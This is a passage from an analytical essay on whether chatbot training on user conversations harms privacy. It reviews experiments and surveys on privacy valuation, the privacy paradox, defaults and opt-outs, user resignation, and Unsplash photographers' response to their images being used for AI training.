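Later work has narrowed the finding somewhat. Tan and colleagues had some participants share their details by signing in with a Google account before putting a price on them. This lowered the prices of only certain items, such as phone numbers and home addresses. If people value data less once they have given it away, every price should have fallen.

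### Disliking disclosure and fearing its consequences

A person might hide their income because they expect a shop to charge them more if it knew, or because they don't like telling strangers what they earn. Lin (2022), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, calls the first motive instrumental and the second intrinsic. The distinction matters to the no-cost claim because a company that never uses the data against the person prevents only the instrumental loss. It could prevent the intrinsic loss only by not collecting the data.

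Lin separated the two in a two-stage experiment. Participants first completed a market research survey about smartwatches, which also included personal questions, such as their income, age and children, that they could decline to answer. They learned only afterwards that a smartwatch maker wanted their answers, and they ticked the ones they were willing to share. Because of this order, Lin also had the answers that participants then refused to share.

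In one group, each extra answer people shared raised their chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point, whatever the answer was. They had never heard of the company, which was fictitious, and had little reason to expect any consequences. Their refusals therefore measured the intrinsic motive. In a second group, the reward also depended on the answers. The company offered more to people with high incomes who planned to buy a digital device, and less to others. The difference between the groups measured the instrumental motive.

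Many of the 2,583 people in the final sample withheld facts that seemed harmless from a company that could do nothing to them. When the company offered no reward and sharing had no consequences, 50 per cent shared their gender, 36 per cent their income and 29 per cent whether they had children. With a reward, these shares rose to 70, 56 and 53 per cent.

The average intrinsic value was small, between $0.14 and $2.37 per item. But one person in twenty valued the least prized item at $2.19 or more, and the most prized at $5.08 or more. Lin estimates that a company wanting a representative set of profiles would have to pay up to $29.72 per person, because a low offer attracts only the people who least mind sharing their data.

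The results also count against the saying that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. People with high incomes were more inclined to keep their incomes private, even though they stood to gain most by revealing them. If only consequences mattered, they should have been the most willing to share.

Lin recruited from a panel of people who regularly answer surveys for rewards. They may mind disclosure less than others do, so the true values may be higher. But the 2020 draft counts a vague worry, such as fear of identity theft, as intrinsic unless it is tied to the company's stated purpose, so some of what Lin measured may be fear of consequences. The data were also mostly one-word facts, which are far less revealing than a conversation about a mother's illness.

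### Selling cheaply and refusing to sell

More recent evidence from social media suggests that many people would sell quite personal data for very little. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (Alizadeh and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 American users of X, formerly Twitter. Alizadeh and Gilardi asked participants whether they would sell their account archive, and the lowest price they would accept. In the first experiment 67 per cent were willing to sell, and in the second 62 per cent. More than 64 per cent named prices within a suggested range of $0.25 to $2, well below the $5 to $10 that researchers had typically offered.

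The suggestion may have lowered the prices participants asked, since people who don't know what an archive is worth will look for a hint. In the marketplace version, participants also learned that a sale would go ahead only if at least 25 buyers would pay their price. With 25 buyers, a price of $0.25 brings in $6.25, which is within the range of the earlier offers. The 25-buyer rule cannot fully explain the low prices, because people who dealt with a single buyer did not ask for significantly more. Alizadeh and Gilardi used a version of the random-offer mechanism to encourage participants to state their true prices, but told them at the end that nobody would collect their data.

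About a third of the participants would not sell their data. Their most common concern was who would use it. Such refusals are a problem for any average price, because the average leaves out people who won't name a figure. *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets*, a 2021 conference poster, reports that many people refuse to put a price on data, and that promising them a share of the profits does not make them more willing.

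*Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* found in experiments that people share less when the recipient can make money by trading their data. Fear that more parties would see the data did not explain this reluctance. Some people seem to object to strangers profiting from their data as well as to strangers seeing it, and equating the price of data with the price of secrecy overlooks that objection.

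### What chatbot users would pay

None of these experiments was about chatbots. In June 2026, Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Zou published the results in July as *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Participants came from an online panel, and Zou weighted their answers to match the ages and education of American AI users.

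Each participant made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, and could pick neither. The plans differed in monthly price and in whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou varied these features independently to separate their effects, and set each choice in the context of a task the participant actually used AI for.

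To turn choices into dollars, Zou used a standard statistical model called a conditional logit. It gives each plan a score that depends on its features and price, plus a random element for everything else:

score = (β₁ × human review) + (β₂ × training) + (β₃ × sponsored answers) + (β₄ × price) + random element

People choose the plan with the higher score. Each β measures how much a feature deters people from choosing a plan. Dividing the β for training by the β for price gives the price increase, in dollars, that would deter people as much as training does. This is the estimated willingness to pay to avoid training.

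The same calculation works with percentages. If two plans are identical, half of users would choose each. If one company then promises not to train on conversations, its plan's share rises by about 3.1 percentage points. Each dollar the company adds to its price lowers that share by about 1.04 points, so an increase of roughly $2.97 (3.1 ÷ 1.04) would cancel the gain.

| Feature avoided | Value per month | Effect on choice | Choices where participants named it as the main reason |
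|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | 11.6 points | 29% |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | 6.7 points | 16% |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | 3.1 points | 16% |

Users would pay nearly four times as much to keep people from reading their conversations as to keep the conversations out of training. The value of avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for tasks that participants considered not sensitive to $15.24 for those they considered highly sensitive, and the value of avoiding training rose from $2.42 to $4.35. The value of avoiding sponsored answers hardly changed with sensitivity. Among the users most concerned about their data, the value of avoiding training approached $7.

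These amounts are probably too high, because nobody actually paid anything. A loss of one point per dollar means that a plan could charge $10 more than an identical rival and lose only about ten points. Real customers would surely be more sensitive to price. If they were twice as sensitive to price and no different otherwise, all three values would halve, and the value for training would fall to about $1.50. Only 18 per cent of the same users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection, which is another reason for caution. Zou presents the figures as relative valuations, not market prices.

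The ratios between the features' values do not depend on the response to price, so they are more trustworthy. But the low figure for training is only the value of avoiding training when human review stays the same. Developers often combine the two, since contractors read and rate some of the conversations that a company uses to improve its model. Under Zou's model, a user who wanted to avoid both would pay the sum of the two values, or $14.17 a month. Someone who thinks of "training" as purely mechanical may put a low price on avoiding it without realizing that it often includes human review, which they mind most.

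The estimates also leave out every choice in which a participant took neither plan, so they describe people willing to take a plan on the terms offered. Some participants may have rejected both plans because they were too expensive, and others because they were not private enough.

### When the risk is unknown

Chatbot users rarely know how likely their data is to leak or be misused. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether this uncertainty changes what people do. Unlike Zou's participants, their 610 participants earned real money that depended on their choices, though the amounts were small.

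Participants in a simulated online shop chose between a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins and one worth 35 coins that an AI system had personalised using their data (50 coins were worth a dollar). If they chose the personalised basket, their data might leak to another seller's pricing algorithm, which would then charge them 30 coins more in the next stage.

Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 per cent. Their expected loss from leaks was 9 coins, which left 26 coins from the personalised basket against 20 from the standard one. Others knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 per cent. Even at 50 per cent, their expected loss would be 15 coins, and the two baskets would be worth the same.

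Two thirds of the participants risked leaking either their preferences, such as their attitudes to risk and fairness, or their gender, age and income range. The other third also gave the AI system their data but faced no leak. Instead, a lottery with the same odds decided whether they paid the extra 30 coins. Because the money at stake was identical, any difference between the groups had to come from the leak itself.

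| Chance of the extra charge | Lottery | Leak of preferences | Leak of demographic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 30% | About 50% chose the AI | About 50% | About 50% |
| Between 10% and 50% | 56% chose the AI | 42% | 34% |

When people knew the odds, the risk of a leak deterred them no more than a lottery did, but when the odds were vague, it deterred many more people than the lottery. A general dislike of unknown odds cannot explain the difference, because the lottery's odds were just as vague. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people facing a vague risk of a leak assume the worst, so they expect little or no profit from personalisation, and even a mild dislike of leaks is enough to make them refuse it. Participants also reported that a leak would feel more like a betrayal than losing a lottery would.

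People may still dislike leaks with known odds. At a risk of 30 per cent, a participant who otherwise cared only about average winnings would have refused the AI only if avoiding the leak was worth at least 6 coins (12 cents) to them. Many could have minded a little and used it anyway. The evidence for the effect of uncertainty is stronger for demographic data than for preferences, where the difference from the lottery was only just statistically significant.

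Participants could next bid for a label guaranteeing no leaks in a second round or, in the lottery groups, for exemption from the lottery. Bidding more than 15 coins made no financial sense, because the personalised basket was worth only 15 coins more than the standard one. People who had used the AI nonetheless bid 17.7 coins on average, while those who had avoided it bid 13.6. The researchers had expected the AI users to bid less, reasoning that their choice to use it showed they worried less.

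Erlei and colleagues take the high bids as a sign of strong demand for privacy labels. However, people bid about as much to escape the lottery as to escape a leak, so they may have been paying for certainty of any kind. The bidding scale also ran from 0 to 30, so careless participants who bid near the middle would have averaged about 15. Later bids are better evidence that people disliked leaks in particular. Participants who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins on average, while those who learned that they had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs.

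### What the prices imply for the first premise

Low prices give the first premise some support. When shoppers in the gift-card experiment chose without already holding a card, most knowingly preferred $2 to anonymity. Zou's participants cared less about training than about sponsored answers. But a low price is still above zero, and $2.97 a month comes to about $36 a year. A person who would accept $2 for their data is no worse off if they receive $2 or something they value as much. Defenders of the no-cost claim can reply that a free chatbot is worth far more than that to its users. This is a reasonable answer for the man who asked for a week of dinners, but it doesn't cover his mother, whose diagnosis the company also received and who may never have used a chatbot.

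A high price, such as Winegar and Sunstein's $80 a month, may not measure how much people lose when they give up privacy. If it did, it would contradict the premise that losing privacy doesn't harm individuals. But people name high figures when they think a company has no right to ask, and someone who wouldn't sell at any price is not claiming to be infinitely worse off without privacy. High prices are therefore better evidence that people feel wronged than that they suffer a harm of that size.

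The instability of the prices is the strongest evidence against the premise. Under an opt-out default, users are in much the same position as the women who received the identified card, because the company already has permission and they must act to withdraw it. Fewer than one in ten of those women switched to the anonymous card. That result alone would suggest that shoppers care little about privacy, but about half of the women who started with anonymity refused to sell it. We would therefore expect few users to opt out even if many of them would have refused to sell their data. Acquisti and colleagues conclude that choices this easily swayed cannot justify claims about what people truly want. By the same reasoning, these choices cannot prove that people value privacy highly.

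Which of the two prices to use depends on who is entitled to the data at the outset. If a user has the right to keep her chats out of training, the relevant price is what she would accept to give up that right, whereas if the company has the right to use them, it is what she would pay to stop it. Low willingness to pay therefore supports the claim that privacy loss costs individuals nothing only if the company starts with the right, which many critics dispute.

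## Why stated concern and behaviour differ

Many people who tell pollsters that they worry about their data do little to protect it. Researchers call this reported gap the privacy paradox. The first premise of the no-cost claim rests on one explanation, that people who leave their data unprotected don't value it much. Several well-known experiments support that explanation. But it assumes that people know what happens to their data and have a workable way to refuse, and users of AI chatbots often lack that knowledge, a way to refuse, or both.

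Researchers have used the term for three different gaps:

- A woman says that privacy matters a great deal to her, then gives a shop her address in return for a discount. This is a gap between a general attitude and an act.
- She says she would not give this particular shop her address, then does so. This is a gap between an intention and an act.
- She says she worries about what a chatbot company does with her conversations, but has never found out what it does. This is a gap between concern and knowledge.

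Of the three gaps, only the one between intention and behaviour looks like a contradiction, and even then the person may have changed their mind. Someone can value privacy highly and still think a discount is worth giving up one address. The gap between concern and knowledge may help cause the other two, because people can't act against a practice they have never heard of.

Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti (2023) point out in *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?* that some of the disagreement is only about the word "paradox". It can mean a real contradiction or an apparent one. Scholars who can explain the gap between concern and behaviour tend to conclude that there is no paradox, while others accept the same explanations and still use the term.

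### Experiments that found a gap

In 2000, Sarah Spiekermann, Jens Grossklags and Bettina Berendt had people shop online with a humanlike 3-D bot that asked them questions. The researchers deliberately made many of the questions unimportant or none of a shop's business, and participants had to sign a form agreeing to the sale of their answers to an anonymous buyer. The researchers expected people who worried about privacy to say less. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) reports that most participants instead disclosed enough in a single session for someone to build a fairly revealing profile of them. For many, this behaviour contrasted sharply with the attitudes they had reported.

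In Germany, Alastair Beresford, Dorothea Kübler and Sören Preibusch let people buy DVDs from one of two otherwise identical shops. Both asked for a name, a postal address and an email address. One also asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for a year of birth and a favourite colour. When the shop that asked about income charged one euro less, nearly everyone bought from it, although 95 per cent of participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information. Cofone (2026) notes in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* that participants showed no preference when the prices were equal. This result is harder to reconcile with their stated concern, because choosing the other shop would have cost them nothing extra.

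Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne, whose 2007 article gave the privacy paradox its name, asked students which personal details they would be willing to disclose. Some weeks later, a supposed market researcher asked the same students for those details, and they disclosed considerably more than they had said they would. The participants were small groups of students, so the size of the gap may not hold for other people. But the researchers asked about the same details both times, so the gap can't be explained by comparing a general attitude with a specific act.

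People may use different mental processes for hypothetical and real choices, as LSE Business Review's *The paradox of wanting privacy but behaving as if it didn't matter* (2018) suggests. If so, what people say they would do is a poor predictor of what they will do, but it would still be unclear which better reflects what they value.

The largest of these experiments took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014, when more than 3,000 students signed up for $100 in Bitcoin and a digital wallet. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which first circulated in 2017. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered a random subset of the students a free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. Students also chose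 between wallets that offered different kinds of privacy. The order in which the wallets appeared on the screen, which the researchers varied, affected which one students picked, often against their stated privacy preferences.

The pizza result is weaker evidence about how people value their own data, because the addresses belonged to friends. It does show that people may hand over someone else's details for a reward as small as pizza. The wallet result counts against using choices to infer values at all. If a student picks a wallet because it came first on the list, the choice is weak evidence of how much privacy the student wanted.

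### Surveys that found a link

Many later surveys have found that people who worry about privacy protect themselves slightly more than others do, which suggests that concern has some effect on behaviour.

*Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media* (Wang, Dienlin and Metzger, 2026) surveyed 1,398 American social media users in early 2023. It asked separately about privacy from other people, such as a boss or a former partner, and from institutions, such as advertisers and governments. For each, it measured how worried participants were and how often they took relevant precautions. Someone worried about a boss might limit posts to chosen contacts, while someone worried about the government might avoid posting anything that could look bad to the police.

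Worry about institutions correlated at 0.25 with precautions against them, and worry about other people correlated at 0.21 with precautions against other people. Worry about institutions therefore accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in precautions against them (the square of the correlation). With a link this weak, many people could worry a lot and take no precautions.

Wang and colleagues' summary of earlier research describes similar findings from studies that used other methods. A 2023 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, found that people who were more concerned about privacy intended to do more to protect it, and did more. Another, from 2017, found that concerned people were no less likely to use social media in general, but that concern was related to specific behaviour, such as what people shared and whether they took precautions.

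Tobias Dienlin and colleagues surveyed the same people three times. People who were more concerned about privacy than others shared less, and people whose concern had grown also shared less than before. Comparing people with their earlier selves rules out some other explanations, such as better-educated people both worrying more and sharing less.

Philipp Masur found that specific worries about how companies used disclosed information to personalise services predicted people's sharing better than general worries about having their online behaviour recorded. Masur used specification curve analysis, which means running the same analysis in many defensible versions to check that the result does not depend on one arbitrary choice.

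That last finding helps explain why earlier studies found no link. Psychologists have long known that general attitudes are poor predictors of specific acts. For example, asking people whether they care about their health won't reveal who will order dessert at a particular meal. *Context-Contingent Privacy Concerns and Exploration of the Privacy Paradox* (Herriger, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 179 studies of privacy and newer technologies, including AI. It found that researchers often ignored details such as how sensitive the data was and who would receive it, and concluded that the gap between concern and behaviour is not inherently paradoxical.

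Unlike the experiments, the surveys rely on people's own reports of their precautions, and someone who has just told a researcher that they worry about privacy may exaggerate how careful they are. Dienlin has also taken a position in this debate, having co-written in 2015 that the paradox "can be considered a relic of the past". Still, the two kinds of evidence are compatible, because concern can make people slightly more careful on average even if most still pick the cheaper DVD.

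### People who dismiss privacy and protect it anyway

Other people express little concern about privacy but object when someone collects their own information. In 2009 Antonin Scalia, a US Supreme Court justice, gave a speech that seemed to belittle worries about online privacy. Joel Reidenberg, a law professor, then had students compile a file on Scalia from the internet. It included Scalia's home address and telephone number, his wife's personal email address and his favourite foods. Scalia called the exercise an example of "abominably poor judgment".

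Colnago and colleagues tested whether such reactions are common. They collected 77 things that people do to protect their privacy, such as lowering their voice, checking that they are alone before writing private emails, or blocking someone on social media. They showed 255 Americans ten of these each, and participants had done an average of 7.7 of them at least once. Three days later the researchers invited the same people to give their views on privacy. Of the 73 in the final sample, 52 expressed at least one dismissive view despite having taken at least one of the precautions.

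That 71 per cent share is high partly because one dismissive answer among dozens was enough for a participant to be counted. The researchers also asked participants who gave dismissive answers whether they might not be particularly concerned about privacy, and counting only those who agreed reduces the share to 27 per cent. The sample is also small, and more than half of the original participants did not return.

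The participants' explanations are more useful than the percentages. The most common was that taking precautions had reduced their concern. Someone who has locked down their accounts can truthfully say that privacy doesn't worry them. Others had acted for different reasons or cared about privacy only in certain situations. Their answers don't mean that they don't value privacy, and people who say they value it but don't act to protect it may value it too.

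### From not protecting to not valuing

Solove calls the reasoning behind the first premise the "behavior valuation argument". Applied to chatbots, it runs as follows:

1. People who value their data will protect it if they can do so cheaply.
2. Chatbot users can protect their data cheaply, for instance by switching off training.
3. Most of them don't.
4. Therefore most of them do not value their data much.

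Users' behaviour can show whether they are worried about data collection only if four conditions hold. They must know what the company does with their data, they must have a choice that they can find and use, that choice must actually protect them, and the company must not have steered them away from it with a misleading design. If any of these conditions fails, a worried user and an indifferent one may both do nothing.

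Solove rejects the argument whether or not these conditions hold, because he thinks behaviour and attitudes concern different things. A buyer who tells a DVD shop her income has judged only the risk of giving that fact to that shop, while her general attitude to privacy covers many other facts and recipients. She has not given up all her privacy either, because she may still expect the shop not to tell her neighbours. She may also think privacy matters to society even if she would pay little to protect her own data, just as someone who never borrows books may want the town to have a library.

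Solove's distinction is a good answer to anyone who concludes from people's choice of a cheap DVD that they do not care about privacy. It works less well against the study by Norberg and colleagues, who had asked students about the same details the students later gave away. A defender of the no-cost claim can also argue, more narrowly, that people may value privacy in general but not mind chatbot companies training on their conversations. Solove's distinction does not refute this reply, because the reply is about a specific decision. Whether the reply succeeds depends on the four conditions.

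### What chatbot users know

In Zou's survey of American AI users, more than 80 per cent said they were concerned about how companies use their conversation data, but roughly 60 per cent did not know whether their main assistant trained on their conversations. Only the 18 per cent already mentioned had ever paid for more privacy. If users do not know that a company trains on their conversations, leaving the training setting unchanged does not show whether they mind.

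Zou also counted how many of five protective measures each person had used: temporary chats, deleting history, memory controls, using the assistant without signing in, and paying for a plan for the sake of privacy. A regression then estimated how this count differed between people who differed in one respect but were alike in the others that the survey measured, such as age, education and the number of assistants they used. In simplified form:

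number of measures = 0.34 × (knows the training policy) + 0.17 × (concern, from 1 to 5) + other factors

People who knew whether their assistant trained on conversations used an average of 0.34 more privacy measures than people who did not know. Each additional point of concern was associated with 0.17 more measures. Zou therefore calls knowledge the dominant predictor and describes the privacy paradox as an information problem.

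The comparison makes knowledge look more important than it is, because a person either knows the policy or doesn't, whereas concern can rise by four points. People with the highest concern take about 0.67 more protective measures than people with the lowest, roughly twice the difference for knowledge. Both concern and knowledge are related to protection, but neither explains much of it. All the factors in the model together account for only 18 per cent of the variation.

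The analysis is also correlational, so it cannot show that teaching people about training would lead them to protect themselves. People may learn about training while protecting themselves, for example by coming across the training policy in the same menu as the option to delete their history. An interest in technology could also lead people both to learn about training and to protect themselves. The five measures do not include opting out of training, so the figures do not show whether people who know about training refuse it.

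One pattern does fit Zou's explanation. Concern was about the same at every age, but older users had taken fewer protective measures, and the oldest were only half as likely as the youngest to know about the training policy. Age differences in technical skill could also explain this pattern.

Experiments are better suited to testing whether information changes behaviour. In the MIT study, Athey and colleagues found that students given more information about privacy trade-offs were no less likely to act against their stated preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information made them more willing to give up data. Solove describes a 2019 study of phone apps in which participants had technical backgrounds and knew more than most people about the risks, but were still unwilling to spend money or much effort on privacy.

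### Knowing the policy without knowing the risk

A person can know that a company trains on conversations without knowing what will happen as a result. Cofone calls this structural uncertainty, meaning that people lack the facts to judge the risk, such as who will receive the data, how they will use it and what the consequences will be. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people who faced a vague risk of a leak became more cautious. Cofone thinks uncertainty can also make people less cautious, because a risk may be too unclear to act on when a company asks for their data.

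The main rival to uncertainty as an explanation is temptation. People may value privacy but give it up because the benefit is immediate and any loss is far off. Cofone ran an online field experiment to separate the two explanations. People who know they will give in to temptation should want to limit their future choices, while people who are uncertain should want to stay free to change their minds as they learn more. Participants' choices favoured flexibility, which Cofone takes as evidence for uncertainty.

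This result supports uncertainty as an explanation but doesn't rule out temptation. Some people give in without expecting to, so they would see no reason to commit themselves in advance. Most people also like to keep their options open in general. But if Cofone is right, chatbot companies offer people the wrong kind of choice about training, because it can't be fully reversed. Someone who opts out of training on ChatGPT after learning of a new risk protects only new conversations, and can't withdraw those the company has already used.

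Cofone and Solove both deny that people are being inconsistent, but they disagree about the remedy. Cofone wants companies to be more open about their practices and people to be able to have their data erased. Solove thinks nobody could ever learn enough to manage their own privacy, and wants the law to regulate what companies do instead of relying on individual choices. The MIT result supports Solove here, at least where openness means giving users more to read.

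A notice that appears when someone is about to share personal details may work better than a policy page. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a copy of ChatGPT's interface with an added warning panel. When a user tried to send a message containing personal details such as a name, address or telephone number, the panel flagged them and let the user remove them, blur them or replace them with invented ones. The panel also had shortcuts to two ChatGPT controls, one of which switched off the use of chats for training.

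Ten computer science students used the copy for tasks such as drafting emails and summarising documents, once without the panel and once with it. Before the sessions, three mentioned masking individual details as a way to protect sensitive information. At least a week afterwards, all ten did. The number who mentioned opting out of training fell from two to one, even though the panel had shown them the switch for it.

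The study had only ten students and no comparison group, so it cannot show how well such notices work in general. The documents were also made up, so the students were not risking their own private information. Still, the difference between the two results suggests that people learn a protective step more easily when they can see its effect. A student can see a telephone number disappear from a message, but switching off training makes no visible change.

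### Defaults and the effort of refusing

People often stick with the default option. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. About 48 per cent were signed up when they had to tick a box to agree, compared with about 96 per cent when they had to tick a box to refuse. Ticking the box took a second in either case, so effort can hardly explain the difference. Some people may have taken the default as a recommendation, and others may not have read the question.

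Apple provided a much larger test in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Users can now refuse with one tap, whereas previously they had to find and change a setting to avoid being tracked. Estimates of how many people agree to tracking depend on the method. The analytics company Flurry reported that about 4 per cent of American users agreed in the first weeks, while other firms reported several times as many, though generally still a minority.

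Apple's tracking prompt meets most of the conditions needed for behaviour to show how much people value their privacy. People learn about the tracking at the moment it matters, they can refuse as easily as accept, and the app must keep working if they refuse. Given this choice, most people refused. Most of them had previously left tracking on, which would have suggested that they did not mind it.

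However, the prompt isn't neutral, because it uses the word "track", which few people like, and gives little information about what advertisers or app makers do with the data. Users also lose nothing noticeable by refusing. The result therefore shows that most people would rather not be tracked, all else being equal, but it doesn't show that they would give up much to avoid it. Tracking for advertisements also differs from AI training, so the share of chatbot users who would refuse a similar prompt could be higher or lower.

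*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 354 Americans who talked to a chatbot for emotional or social support at least once a month, and asked about their use of privacy controls. Each participant considered four of nine common controls, so about 157 people saw each one. Of those shown the training opt-out, 14 per cent said they had used it for emotional conversations. Of those shown the option to delete a conversation, 46 per cent had used it, and 25 per cent of those shown the option to delete an account and its data had done so.

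The 14 per cent opt-out rate is self-reported by a group with unusually private conversations, so the rate for all users could be quite different. Companies' internal records would be a better source. But the rate is less striking if most users don't know the policy. In Zou's sample, about 40 per cent knew whether their assistant trained on conversations. If the same were true of this group, and only people who knew had opted out, about a third of those who knew would have done so. This is only a rough guide because the two samples differ.

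Companies can also discourage refusal by how they present choices. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested manipulative designs, known as dark patterns, by offering people a dubious identity-theft protection plan. Mildly manipulative screens more than doubled the share who accepted it, and aggressive ones nearly quadrupled it. Chatbot settings are less manipulative than those screens, and even a loaded label like OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone" has no effect on people who never open the menu. For AI training, the default and users' ignorance of it probably matter more than misleading wording.

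People whose details appear on someone else's website usually cannot control whether those details are scraped, so their failure to opt out is not evidence of what they prefer.

### Resignation

Some people don't try to protect their privacy because they think it won't help. Solove considers this a rational response. Protecting one's privacy means reading policies and changing settings for a huge number of organisations, and no one can foresee how those organisations will combine and analyse the data over the years. Each setting may take only a minute, but the task never ends, and one forgotten account can expose the information that the other settings were meant to protect.

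*The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), a national survey of Americans by Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper, classed 58 per cent of respondents as resigned, meaning that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little. Anyone who studied only these people's behaviour would think they were indifferent.

Kwesi and colleagues found a more extreme form of resignation among chatbot users. When explaining their answers, 59 of the 354 participants (16.7 per cent) wrote that no control could really protect them. One compared chatbots to Facebook, where users can delete their accounts but cannot make the company delete its copy of their data. The researchers did not ask everyone directly about resignation, so more participants may hold this view.

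Participants particularly doubted the training opt-out. They rated how each control would change their sense of protection, on a seven-point scale from a strong decrease to a strong increase. Of the nine controls, the opt-out had the lowest odds of a higher rating, a quarter of those for a delete button. This result compares the opt-out with deletion, so it does not mean that the opt-out made people feel less protected than having no control. In their comments, some participants could not tell whether their words would train "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Others feared that their words would turn up in strangers' conversations whatever they chose.

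Kwesi and colleagues suggest that the switch alerted many participants to a threat they had not considered. If so, informing people about training may worry them without leading them to opt out. Participants preferred deletion because they understood it, though deleting a conversation does not undo training that has already happened.

Evidence on whether resignation weakens the link between concern and action is mixed. Wang and colleagues expected concern to influence behaviour less among people who were cynical about privacy, but it had slightly more influence. They measured cynicism with items about motivation, such as "I am not particularly motivated to protect my private information online". A person can be highly motivated and still believe that protection is hopeless, so the scale may have missed many resigned people. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which people took more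 precautions if they believed that precautions work, while confidence in their own ability to take them made no difference.

Resigned users may be too pessimistic about keeping their data out of training, because the opt-outs cover most new conversations if companies follow their stated policies. Someone who doesn't opt out because they wrongly believe it does nothing misses a chance to protect themselves, but their inaction isn't evidence that they don't care.

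### People who know and carry on

Defenders of the first premise can accept much of this but argue that plenty of people understand the exchange well enough and prefer the service. A student who gets hours of free tutoring from a chatbot may know that the company trains on the conversations and still think the exchange worthwhile. Researchers call this weighing of benefits against risks the privacy calculus. *The Privacy Paradox* (Barth and de Jong, 2017) reviewed 32 papers covering 35 theories of why stated concern and behaviour differ. It found that the theories explain disclosure in two main ways. People either weigh the risks against the benefits or judge that there is little or no risk.

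Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler's study of Gmail offers some support for the reply. They asked people about Google's automatic scanning of emails at the time. Solove reports that respondents rated the scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35 per cent would pay for a version without it, and half of those would pay no more than $15 a year. The question described the scanning, so ignorance of it cannot explain these answers. In Zou's experiment, too, price was the most common main reason for choosing a plan, at 38 per cent of choices, ahead of every privacy feature.

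Defenders can also argue that the 60 per cent who don't know whether a chatbot trains on their messages may not care enough to look, since they could find out in a few minutes. This is plausible for some of them, but a person who uses dozens of apps and websites would have to check every one, and check again whenever a policy changed. Many people also don't suspect that there is anything to look up. Apple's prompt is a useful test because it spared people the trouble of finding out. If they had been ignorant because they didn't care, at least half of them should have tapped "Allow".

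The reply is therefore right about many users, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the first premise needs. Their behaviour suggests that they value a free and useful service more than keeping their conversations out of training. It doesn't show that they are indifferent to training, and most would probably refuse it if refusing were as easy as accepting. It also doesn't show that they have judged the risk correctly. The student with the free tutor may have chosen well, but that depends on what the company and others later do with the conversations, which the student could not have known.

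## How people react when their own work or posts are used for training

Photographers and illustrators are better placed than most chatbot users to refuse AI training. They often learn when a website supplies their work to AI developers, and they can respond by publishing less there. Many have done so, which suggests some people will give up something they value to keep their work out of training data. But most of this evidence concerns income and copyright more than privacy.

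### The Unsplash experiment

Unsplash is a stock photography site with some six million images from about 360,000 contributors. Anyone may use most of the images for free, even commercially. In August 2020 the company released a set of 25,000 images for uses that included training commercial AI. It didn't pay the photographers or let them opt out, although they could delete their images or close their accounts. It announced the release on its blog, and new members receive a newsletter summarising the blog by default.

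In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (2024, revised 2025), Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues treated the release as a natural experiment, an event that sorts people into groups almost as an experimenter would. Unsplash wanted nature photographs that its editors had selected for quality, and more than 25,000 qualified. Its database query did not specify an order, so whether an image was included depended largely on how the database happened to retrieve the results.

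The researchers compared 8,298 contributors who had at least one image in the set with 3,754 whose images qualified but missed the cut. They counted each person's monthly uploads from 18 months before the release to almost three years after it, and then calculated a "difference in differences":

effect of the release = (change in uploads by included contributors) − (change in uploads by excluded contributors)

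Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the pandemic. This works only if both groups' uploads would have changed by the same amount without the release. The gap between the groups had been stable for the previous 18 months, which supports that assumption.

After the release, included contributors uploaded about one photo a month fewer than the comparison predicted. Their previous average was 2.9, so uploads fell by 37 or 38 per cent, which the researchers round to 40. Included contributors were also slightly more likely to leave. By May 2023 about 4.5 per cent of them had no images on the site, compared with 3.8 per cent of excluded contributors. (The paper's text swaps these two rates, but its regression results and abstract support the order given here.) The images in the set were slightly more likely than comparable images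 to stay online. Contributors who objected mostly held back new photos instead of deleting old ones, perhaps because developers could already have downloaded those.

Contributors with several images in the set cut their uploads by 45 per cent, and those with only one by 22 per cent. Professionals also reacted more strongly. People who advertised on their profile that they were available for hire uploaded about 1.6 fewer photos a month, while others uploaded 0.7 fewer. The overall drop in uploads grew from 34 per cent to 49 per cent after August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion became publicly available.

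Peukert and colleagues also followed 1,084 contributors who posted on Instagram. Included contributors in this group uploaded less to Unsplash but no less to Instagram, so they had not given up sharing photos online. They had not moved their work to Instagram either. The researchers could see only each person's 20 most recent Instagram posts, so they left out some very active users.

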